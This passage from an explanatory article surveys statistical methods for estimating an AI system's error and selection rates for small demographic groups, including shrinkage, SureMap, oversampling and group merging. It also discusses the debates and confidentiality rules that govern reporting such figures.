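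Σ (n/σ²) × (predicted rate − observed rate)² + λ × (sum of the absolute coefficients)

The first part makes the predictions fit the observed rates, especially those of large groups. The second part, a lasso penalty, sets many coefficients to exactly zero. The regression reproduces the separate rates if λ is zero and gives every group the same rate if λ is very large. The analyst chooses λ by cross-validation, repeatedly fitting the regression on nine-tenths of the data and checking it on the rest.

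The method works best when a few shared characteristics explain most of the differences. Suppose a tool's accuracy is 4 points lower for Hispanic patients and 6 points lower for patients over 80. The regression can then predict a 10-point shortfall for Hispanic patients over 80, even if the data contain few such patients. If the true shortfall is 25 points because the two disadvantages compound, a small group will rarely have enough data to overcome the penalty, and the estimate will understate the shortfall.

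Herlihy and colleagues tested the method on a model that predicts whether diabetes patients will return to hospital. They treated 73,988 admissions as the whole population, drew samples of 5,000 and compared the estimates with the known figures. One sample had only six Hispanic women over 80, and nearly half of its 32 groups had fewer than 25 patients.

Structured regression was much more accurate than separate estimates, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Its squared error for selection rates was lowest at a moderate λ, so it was also more accurate than giving every group the same rate. Its 95% intervals were up to 20% narrower than the ordinary ones and still contained the true value about 95% of the time.

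Two simpler forms of shrinkage, including empirical Bayes, were about as accurate, so most of the gain came from shrinkage itself. An earlier Bayesian regression method was clearly less accurate, and its narrow intervals excluded the true value too often.

A second test, on speech recognition, shows that the amount of shrinkage depends on what counts as a record. The data had 4,282 audio clips from only 105 speakers. When the researchers treated every clip as independent, the regression moved the error rates slightly towards the average. When they used one figure per speaker, the intervals were much wider and the regression moved the rates further towards the average. In both cases, the regression raised the estimated error rate for White women, who had the lowest, and reduced it for Black men, who had the highest.

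### SureMap

Khodak, Mackey and colleagues (2024) developed SureMap, a related method that needs only each group's average, its number of records and an estimate of σ², so a hospital can use it without sharing patient records. SureMap assumes that the noise in each average is roughly normal, and that a group's true rate is the sum of an overall level and effects for its race, sex, age and their combinations.

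The analyst has to decide how strongly to shrink each kind of effect. SureMap does this with Stein's unbiased risk estimate, or SURE, which estimates how far the shrunk rates are from the true ones although the true ones are unknown. For simple shrinkage of d groups towards a fixed value c, it is

estimated error = (1/d) × [Σ n(1 − w)²(r − c)² + 2σ² Σ w − dσ²]

where r is a group's observed rate and w is the weight on it. The first term grows when shrinkage moves a rate far from what was observed. The second grows when the estimates follow the observed rates closely, noise included. SureMap searches for the amounts of shrinkage that make the total smallest. It uses all the records for this, while cross-validation has to set some aside.

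Khodak and colleagues compared SureMap with separate estimates for each group, a single pooled estimate for all groups, and structured regression. SureMap was significantly more accurate than all three on the diabetes and Adult data, and the improvement was largest for groups with few records. On a speech dataset, pooling was the most accurate method when data were extremely scarce, but it soon lost this advantage as more data became available.

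The gains were larger when several organisations tested the same model. Khodak and colleagues trained an income model on Californian data and evaluated it on small samples from 50 other states and territories. Combining the summary figures halved the typical state's average error compared with separate estimates, and improved the estimates in 48 of the 50. Even one additional organisation's data helped. Estimates for a small racial group can therefore draw on data from the same group elsewhere, as well as from other groups nearby.

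Khodak and colleagues warn that shrinkage biases results "towards *less disparity*" and could lead to overly optimistic conclusions about fairness. They advise analysts to examine confidence intervals too, but an interval calculated with the same assumptions will help less if those assumptions hid the disparity.

The tests also provide little evidence about the smallest groups. Khodak and colleagues needed at least 40 records per group in the full data to know the true rates, so they left smaller groups out of the comparison. Herlihy and colleagues used four racial categories for the diabetes patients, including "other", while Khodak and colleagues used six with the same dataset.

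If an analyst compares groups by race alone, SureMap amounts to ordinary shrinkage, because the groups share only the overall level. An analyst with granular data could restore some structure by treating the coarse category, such as Asian, as a shared characteristic. Estimates for Hmong patients would then move towards those for other Asian patients, by an amount that depends on how much the Asian groups differ.

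### Starting from a model of the majority

Another way to borrow information from the largest group is to model that group first and then estimate how a smaller group differs from it. Xu, Maity and Dubin (2026) used this approach in *Robust inference for risk heterogeneity under group imbalance* to study deaths in American intensive care units. Their data had 37,043 White patients but only 522 Asian patients. Overall death rates were similar, at 9.8% for White patients and 9.4% (49 deaths) for Asian patients. But among patients admitted with cardiac arrest, 21% of White patients and 41% of Asian patients (11 of 27) died.

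With so few deaths, a regression with many variables needs a penalty to give stable results, and the penalty pulls the estimated differences between Asian and White patients towards zero. Xu and colleagues correct for this bias and for errors in the model of White patients. Their method found differences by diagnosis that ordinary regressions missed, whether or not those regressions used a penalty. The method measures differences in patients' risk, not in a system's errors, but a fairness analyst who uses penalised regression faces the same bias. Removing the bias makes the estimate noisier, and the noise increases as the group's share of the data gets smaller.

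### Collecting more records

All these methods make better use of the existing records. Collecting more records from the small group would reduce the uncertainty without any assumption that the group resembles other groups.

Detecting the gap between 60% and 80% in the invented example would take 83 ill people from group C. An analyst who recruited from the whole population would have to screen about 83,000 people to find them. With oversampling (deliberately recruiting more members of a small group), the analyst would need to recruit only about 330 people from group C.

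Oversampling a small group only slightly reduces the precision of estimates for large groups. Suppose the analyst still screens 5,000 people but replaces 300 members of group A with 300 members of group C. The standard error of group A's true positive rate rises from 1.4 to 1.5 points, while group C's falls from 22 to about 5.5. Each group's rate remains valid if recruitment within the group is random. To calculate an overall rate, the analyst has to weight each group by its share of the population, because group C is now overrepresented in the sample.

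Machine learning researchers also use "oversampling" to mean copying existing records. Copying may help train a model, but it adds no evidence to an evaluation. Copying the records of group C's five ill people 16 times would make the standard error look about four times smaller, even though nobody new had been screened.

Combining several years of data also keeps the group separate, as in the British crime survey and the federal hiring guidelines. But group C has five ill people a year, so it would need 17 years of data to reach 83, and the tool would probably have changed several times by then.

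### External records in a COVID-19 study

Researchers sometimes have many records that lack the system's predictions or the outcomes. Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2023), in *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups*, tried to use such records to check a model that helped an American health system decide which COVID-19 patients to transfer to a special hospital. In an earlier analysis they had merged everyone who was neither White nor Black into one group, which they write had "little utility".

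They measured errors against what would have happened without a transfer, because a successful transfer can make a correct warning look like a false alarm. Few patients in a small group were both left untransferred and wrongly classified, so they rewrote the group's false negative rate as

overall false negative rate × (group's share of missed patients / group's share of all patients who would become seriously ill)

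If 20% of all patients who would become seriously ill are missed, and a group makes up 2% of those patients but 3% of the ones missed, the group's miss rate is 30%. The researchers estimated the two shares with models that use everyone's medical history, so the calculation draws on data from many patients outside the group.

This method requires the strong assumption that race gives no further information about a patient's risk once the patient's medical history is known. That may be false if hospitals record some groups' illnesses less completely. In simulations that violated the assumption, the estimates remained fairly accurate.

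The external data came from 8,449 other patients in the same health system. Their records had no risk scores or COVID-19 outcomes but could help estimate how race relates to medical history. The method gives the external data more weight when this improves predictions of race among the 3,649 COVID-19 patients. The weight was 0.004, so the external records contributed almost nothing. Most of the improvement came from rewriting the error rate.

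The new method gave a much more precise estimate for Black patients, who included only 11 missed cases. American Indian and Alaska Native patients made up 1.5% of the COVID-19 patients, or about 55 people. The old method estimated that the model missed 100% of those in this group who would become seriously ill, and could not produce an interval. The new method gave a more plausible figure, but its interval ran from 0% to 100%. Wastvedt and colleagues acknowledge that groups can still be too small for their method.

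The external file was also less helpful than its size suggests, because only about 1% of its patients, roughly 85 people, were American Indian or Alaska Native. Although the researchers objected to merging groups, they combined 14 Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients with Asian patients and removed patients who had marked "other" or more than one race.

### Merging as the extreme case of shrinkage

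Merging is an extreme case of shrinkage. Suppose an analyst shrinks each granular group's rate towards the rate of its coarse category, with λ controlling the amount of shrinkage. When λ is zero, every group keeps its own rate. As λ grows without limit, every group's rate approaches the category's rate, which is the rate merging would give. Merging therefore assumes that groups within the category do not differ, regardless of the data.

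A compromise is usually safer. In the earlier example, an analyst wanted to estimate the rate for a group of 40 and could merge it with another 160 people. Merging gives the group's own rate 20% of the weight. The middle column of this table gives it 60%:

| True difference | Separate | 60% weight on own rate | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 6.3 points | 4.0 points | 2.8 points |
| 7.1 points | 6.3 | 4.9 | 6.3 |
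| 14.1 points | 6.3 | 6.9 | 11.7 |
| 21.2 points | 6.3 | 9.4 | 17.2 |

The compromise improves on the separate estimate when the true difference is up to about 12 points, while merging does so only up to 7. When the groups differ widely, the compromise distorts the small group's estimate less than merging does. It also keeps the small group in its own row, where readers can see its estimate and number of records.

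For group C, the choice of method changes both the figure and what the figure describes:

| Method | True positive rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | 60% | 23% to 88% |
| Bayesian with a flat prior | 57% | 22% to 88% |
| Shrunk towards the common rate | 73% | 60% to 85% |
| Merged with group B | 70% | 64% to 75% |
| Separate, with 80 ill people recruited | 60% if the rate stays the same | 49% to 70% |

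Merging gives the narrowest interval, but 280 of the 285 people it is based on belong to group B. The shrunk estimate is for group C, but it depends mostly on groups A and B. Only the method in the last row would give strong evidence about group C itself, and the analyst would have to recruit 300 more of its members.

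## Arguments over reporting, merging or withholding a small group

An analyst who cannot recruit more members of a small group must still decide what to publish about those already in the data. Researchers disagree about the statistics and about whether publishing a wrong figure, a merged figure or no figure does the most harm.

### Harm to groups that disappear from the data

The Women's Health Initiative is an American study that enrolled 161,808 women aged 50 to 79 in the 1990s. In *Taking action to advance the study of race and ethnicity*, Garcia, Follis and colleagues (2022) set out the study's guidance on using race in research. They write that combining "all other" racial and ethnic groups "has no valid scientific rationale", because the result is not informative about any of them. They accept, however, that researchers may combine named groups to gain statistical power if they have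 a clear scientific justification.

A study that merges groups when it collects data may be unable to separate them later. This study's original form had a single box for "Asian or Pacific Islander". A new form separated the two in 2003, and the study now has 3,278 women in specific Asian groups and 137 Pacific Islanders. It also counts as Asian another 747 women who ticked the merged box but never completed the new form. If Pacific Islanders are as common among these women as among those who completed it, about 30 of the 747 are in the wrong group and can't be identified.

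Schwabish and Feng (2021) argue in the Urban Institute's *Do No Harm Guide* that merging groups harms communities because officials use the figures to distribute money and services. Using census survey data from 2019, they found that poverty rates ranged from 4.5% to 27.8% among groups that analysts often merge as "Asian or Pacific Islander". Among American Indian and Alaska Native groups, rates ranged from 5.9% (Aleut) to 36.9% (Sioux). They compared 139 categories, some of them small, so sampling error probably exaggerates the extremes. Merged figures also give a community little evidence to use when asking for resources. Calvin Chang, who works with Pacific Islander communities at the University of California, Los Angeles, told them that he could never ask a policymaker for resources on the grounds that "other" lacks them.

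The usual defense of merging small groups is that merged data are better than none. In the Population Reference Bureau's *Building Up Communities by Breaking Down Data*, a researcher describes merging groups because the alternative was "tables full of missing data". The Economic Policy Institute similarly defends broad racial categories, saying that they lump different people together but are consistent enough for comparisons over time.

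Both points are reasonable, but instead of merging the group or leaving its figure blank, the analyst can publish the figure with its interval or state that the sample is too small. PRB notes that such a statement is useful because it signals a gap in the data. Heather Krause, a data specialist whom Schwabish and Feng interviewed, blames such gaps on the people who design and fund surveys, because she considers small samples of underrepresented groups a choice.

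### Treating groups as interchangeable

In *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020) object both to merging and to how fairness metrics compare racial groups. They argue that metrics that test only whether the groups' rates are equal treat the groups as interchangeable, although each group faces its own kind of discrimination. Merging groups applies the same assumption to the data.

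*Identities are not Interchangeable* (Wang, 2025) applies this argument to people whom the main categories leave out. Counting multiracial people in more than one racial group can be informative because they share characteristics with several, but counting nonbinary people as both men and women could be harmful because they fit neither category. A rule that works for one residual category may therefore be wrong for another.

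Hanna and colleagues also question the separate categories. The race a person ticks on a form may differ from the race other people see, and perceived race is often the better measure for studying discrimination. One of ProPublica's reporters told them he did not know how Broward County had classified the defendants in the COMPAS data. An analyst who treats the file's 18 Native American defendants as a separate group may therefore be grouping people who only looked Native American to an official.

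It is hard to know how far to take this criticism. The United States recognises 574 American Indian and Alaska Native nations, and an analyst who refused to merge any of them could publish almost nothing. Hanna and colleagues want researchers to justify the racial categories they use, but not to abandon them, because race has real effects on people's lives. Wang suggests choosing groups by context, for example groups that the law protects or that have faced discrimination in the setting where the system operates.

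Wang also accepts that a combined analysis can be enough to show that a supposedly fair system discriminates. If the true merged rate is below the majority's, the rate for at least one of the merged groups must be too. Although a merged rate cannot rule out discrimination, it can reveal it, so the statement by Garcia and colleagues is too sweeping. Their demand for a justification is still valid.

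### Sixty-three children compared with 8,517

Publishing an unreliable figure can also harm a community. The Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development Study follows about 11,800 American children recruited at the age of nine or ten. A 2020 paper by Assari used the study's data to argue that having well-educated, well-paid parents protects Native American and Pacific Islander children less than White children against a high body mass index.

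*Five recommendations for using large-scale publicly available data to advance health* (White, Demuth and colleagues, 2022) criticises that paper, which compared 63 Native American and Pacific Islander children with 8,517 White children. Only four of the 63 were in the highest category of parental education and eight in the highest category of family income, compared with 3,930 and 4,842 of the White children. The mean of four children has a standard error of half a standard deviation, so one unusually heavy child could create the pattern. White and colleagues fear that policymakers could cite the result to justify cutting support for education and employment in Native communities.

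The shortage may have been partly avoidable. The full study has more than 280 American Indian and Alaska Native children, depending on how researchers count multiracial children, and White and colleagues could not tell why the analysis included so few.

One of their objections is weaker. They point out that the reported effects explained less than 0.25% of the variation in BMI, but almost any finding about a very small group looks trivial by this measure. The 63 children were only 0.7% of the sample, so even if their average BMI had differed from that of White children by half a standard deviation, the difference would have explained only about 0.18% of the variation.

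The 63 children were already a merged group, so the case gives less support for leaving small groups out than it seems to. White and colleagues call this "ethnic gloss", the use of a single label for peoples with different cultures, languages and circumstances. Merging hid any difference between Native American and Pacific Islander children and still left a cell of four. White and colleagues want researchers to involve Native communities in choosing questions and interpreting results, and to work with tribal review boards, but they do not ask them to stop studying small groups.

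Saragosa-Harris, Chaku and colleagues (2022), in *A practical guide for researchers and reviewers using the ABCD Study*, go further and suggest that researchers could sometimes choose not to report results by demographic group, to avoid damaging interpretations. This is easier to defend for claims about children's bodies than for a fairness analysis, which usually evaluates a system. If an unreliable figure wrongly suggests that a tool misses ill Native American patients, the result will probably be an unnecessary investigation of the tool, but if the problem is real and researchers withhold the figure, patients are harmed. The argument for withholding is stronger when readers might mistake the system's output for a fact about the group, as with a high rate of "likely to reoffend" labels.

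### Rules that suppress small cells

White and colleagues also warn that small cells threaten confidentiality. Someone who knew where a child took part, the child's race and the parents' education might recognise one of the four children.

Many agencies therefore set a minimum count. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which run the largest US public health insurance programmes, do not let researchers publish counts of 1 to 10 from their patient data, or percentages that would reveal such counts. This rule serves a different purpose from the National Center for Health Statistics' minimum of 30 records, which concerns reliability. Eight cases among 4,000 people give a precise rate, but the Medicare rule would still forbid publishing it.

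Withholding a small group's count often fails to keep it confidential, because readers can calculate it from the other numbers. Suppose a table shows that a tool flagged 1,004 people, of whom 800 were White and 201 Black, and withholds the count for Pacific Islanders, the only other group. Any reader can subtract to get three. The analyst therefore has to withhold a second number, and if that number belongs to another small group, both groups disappear from the table. Merging the two groups avoids this. Confidentiality can therefore justify a merger even when the groups' rates differ, although it doesn't make the merged rate any more informative about either group.

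Percentages of 0% and 100% need care at any group size. If a report shows that a tool flagged every member of a group, anyone who knows that a particular member was in the data learns that the tool flagged that person.

These rules can conflict with audit rules. New York City's auditors must publish the number of applicants and the selection rate even for tiny groups. The city's own example includes four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men, which would break the Medicare rule. The difference is partly justified, because a diagnosis is usually more sensitive than the result of a hiring test. Being in a study is often even less sensitive. The Women's Health Initiative's published tables, for example, list two Samoan women.

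### What medical journals ask about "Other"

Medical journals have more detailed rules on merged categories than most fairness research follows. The main source is the American Medical Association's style manual, whose committee published *Updated Guidance on the Reporting of Race and Ethnicity* (Flanagin, Frey and Christiansen, 2021). According to Review Education Group's *AMA Offers New Guidelines on Race and Ethnicity Reporting*, the guidance is that the label "other" is uninformative and possibly pejorative, and that researchers should define what it includes.

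A preview of the guidance in Science Editor (2020) describes a study with 200 White participants, 100 Black participants and 100 "of other race/ethnicity". It advises the editor to press the author to explain the last category, because readers do not know the background of a quarter of the participants. It also advises against the term "non-White", which defines people by what they are not.

The *Suggested Race Ethnicity Language Data Interpretation Guide* allows researchers to use "other" if it was a category on the original form and they report what it contains. It asks them to be as specific as possible, even about groups that make up a small percentage of participants. It also advises against using "People of Color" in research reports unless the term comes from the database.

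Several of the social media and depression studies would have needed changes under these rules. Huang and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues used "non-White", and Aguirre and colleagues used "people of color". A label such as "Black (60), Asian (35) and Hispanic (25)" shows which group dominates the merged rate and lets readers judge whether the result could describe the smallest group, although it would not have made the estimates more precise.

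Schwabish and Feng suggest replacing "other" with phrases such as "identity not listed". These are more polite, and more accurate for people who ticked a residual box. But they would be misleading for people who ticked "Samoan" if the analyst later merged them into a combined category, because the form did list their identity.

### When merged groups share an exposure

An analyst has a good reason to merge groups if the same feature of a system affects all of them. Suppose a lender's identity check fails when a name contains an apostrophe or an accent mark, and such names are common among its Native Hawaiian and Native American applicants. A merged approval rate would then help measure the effect of that fault, even if the two groups have little else in common.

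The analyst needs evidence that the groups share this exposure. Error logs could show that the check rejects these names in both groups. The analyst could also resubmit the same applications without the marks and count how many decisions change. If the software always gives the same answer to the same input, this count is exact for those applicants, however few they are. Sampling error matters only when the analyst generalises to future applicants.

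Researchers can also look at members of both groups whose names have no such marks. If the lender approves them less often than similar White applicants too, the name check does not fully explain the gap, and the remaining causes may differ between the groups. A nonsignificant difference between the two groups' rates is not good evidence that they share an exposure. White and colleagues likewise ask researchers to consider which influences members of a broad category share, such as the effects of colonisation, and which differ, such as language and economic circumstances.

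Once the analyst knows the cause, race may not be the best way to group people. White applicants named O'Brien have the same problem, so a group of everyone whose name contains a mark such as an apostrophe would be larger and match the fault more closely. Merging racial groups is mainly useful when the analyst knows the cause but the file does not record who was exposed to it, for example because someone removed the names.

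When two small groups are exposed to the same problem, that justifies merging them only for outcomes the problem affects in the same way for both. The Twitter tools that recognised four racial groups could not correctly label Native American or Pacific Islander users, so a merged labelling error rate would describe both groups well. But a moderation tool might delete the two groups' posts at different rates, and the shared labelling problem would not justify merging those rates.

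### Four ways to report on 15 applicants

Suppose the lender approved 600 of 1,000 White applicants (60%), 21 of 45 Native American applicants (47%) and 6 of 15 Native Hawaiian applicants (40%). The table shows what it could publish about the 15:

| Approach | What the report contains | What readers learn about the 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Counts only | "15 applicants; approval rate withheld" | They were in the data |
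| Rate with interval | 6 of 15, or 40% (20% to 64%) | Their approval rate may be far below 60%, or about the same |
| Merged rate with members listed | 27 of 60, or 45% (33% to 58%); 45 Native American and 15 Native Hawaiian | The lender probably approves at least one of the two groups less often |
| Qualitative evidence | An account of why the lender rejected nine of them | Whether a specific fault affected them |

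Under the Medicare rule, the lender could publish only the first row or the merged rate, because the six approvals and nine rejections are both too few to publish. Publishing the count of applicants at least shows that the group exists. Schwabish and Feng praise a ProPublica online tool on unemployment that did something similar. Readers could select very small groups, such as Native American men without a high school degree, and saw a message that the data were insufficient.

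The separate rate is weak evidence by itself. If the lender's true approval rate for Native Hawaiian applicants were 60%, it would still approve six or fewer out of 15 about one time in ten. But if 20 lenders each published such a figure, a researcher could combine 300 applicants and estimate the group's average approval rate with a standard error of about 3 points. Merged rates cannot be combined this way, because each lender's category has a different mix of people. Shrunken estimates cannot be either, unless the original counts are published. Garcia and colleagues instead support reporting every group as an ethical responsibility, though they advise caution with small samples. The main risk of reporting the separate rate is that readers will quote the 40% and ignore the interval.

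The merged rate gives the clearest evidence of a disparity because it differs from the White rate by about 2.3 standard errors. However, three-quarters of the merged applicants are Native American, so the rate mostly reflects their outcomes. To keep the Native Hawaiian count confidential, the lender must also avoid publishing the Native American count elsewhere, because subtracting 21 from 27 would reveal it.

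Wang suggests supplementing the statistics with qualitative evidence when a group is too small for them to be reliable. Here, the lender could read the nine rejected applications and interview the applicants. If it found that the identity check had wrongly rejected five of them, it could fix the fault without waiting for more data. Hanna and colleagues cite a review of 13 US jurisdictions in which researchers found serious problems without comparing error rates. In nine of the jurisdictions, predictive policing systems had used data from periods when the authorities were investigating the police for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal practices.

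Case reviews do not show how common a fault is among future applicants. To conclude that the fault affects Native Hawaiians more than White applicants, the lender would have to review White applicants' rejections too. People who agree to an interview may differ from those who refuse, and a detailed quotation can identify someone more easily than a count. Interviews also take time from a small community that may already receive many such requests.

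The lender can combine these approaches. If confidentiality allows, it should publish the separate rate with its interval and describe what it learned from the rejected applications. If the same fault affects both groups, it should also publish the merged rate. If it has to hide the six approvals, it can publish the merged rate, state how many applicants each group had, and describe the fault without details that could identify anyone.
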